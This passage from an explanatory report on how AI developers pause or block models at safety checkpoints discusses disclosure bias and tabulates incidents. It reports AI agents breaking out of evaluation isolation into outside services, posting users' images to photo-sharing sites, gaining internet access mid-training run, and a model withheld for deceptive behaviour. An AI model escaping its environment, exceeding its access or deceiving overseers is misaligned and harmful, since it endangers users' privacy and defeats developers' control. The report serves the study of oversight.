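Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies themselves. The July breach is the best documented because METR and Redwood Research investigated it separately. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's own report for including almost none of the models' original reasoning and nothing about what employees were thinking. Without knowing what employees were thinking, it is hard to tell whether they missed the early warnings, misread them or felt unable to act on them.

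Some failures became public only because of a larger one, the July breach, so a count of incidents made in early July would have missed them. After the breach, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also got into other outside websites and services, including Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum. It also found more than 50 instances of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

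Companies have even less reason to publish near misses and uneventful passes. Suppose a developer makes 40 checkpoint decisions in a year (all figures invented). It correctly passes 36 models, correctly stops 3, and wrongly passes 1 that later causes harm. If only the 3 stops and the accident become public, the checkpoint appears to fail a quarter of the time, although it was wrong once in 40 decisions. If the accident stays secret, the checkpoint appears never to fail. Readers can therefore use the cases here to learn how a checkpoint goes wrong, but not to estimate how often it does.

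In the table, "fixed" means that the company had settled that part of the response beforehand, and "improvised" means that it apparently had not.

| Case | Step | Criterion set beforehand? | When the failure came to light | Response | Length of the stop, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | External release | Not for sycophancy | After harm, in public use | Improvised return to the previous version | Permanent for that update |
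| OpenAI's long-running model, reported July 2026 | Internal use | Yes, but the tests missed these failures | During limited use | Improvised pause in access | Ended with new tests, training and monitoring |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Evaluation | Isolation assumed | After harm | Improvised | Two weeks for some RL training. Largest run held until 28 August, when new requirements were in place |
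| Astra, August 2026 | Development and internal use | Yes, the Critical threshold | At the checkpoint, before known harm | Duty to add safeguards fixed, details improvised | Varied. Each workload resumed when it met the new controls |
| Internet access, September 2026 | RL run | Yes, two assumptions in the safety case | During the run, 12 minutes after the escape | Alert rule and automatic stop fixed, wider pause improvised | A reported 11 days, until a fix and further testing. Permanent for the model involved |
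| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | External release | Yes, but with no published number | At the checkpoint, before release | Blocking the launch fixed in principle since 2025, later steps improvised | Permanent for that version. Successor followed in November |
| Anthropic's breaches, disclosed July 2026 | Evaluations, then RL environments | Isolation assumed | After harm | Apparently improvised | Several weeks |
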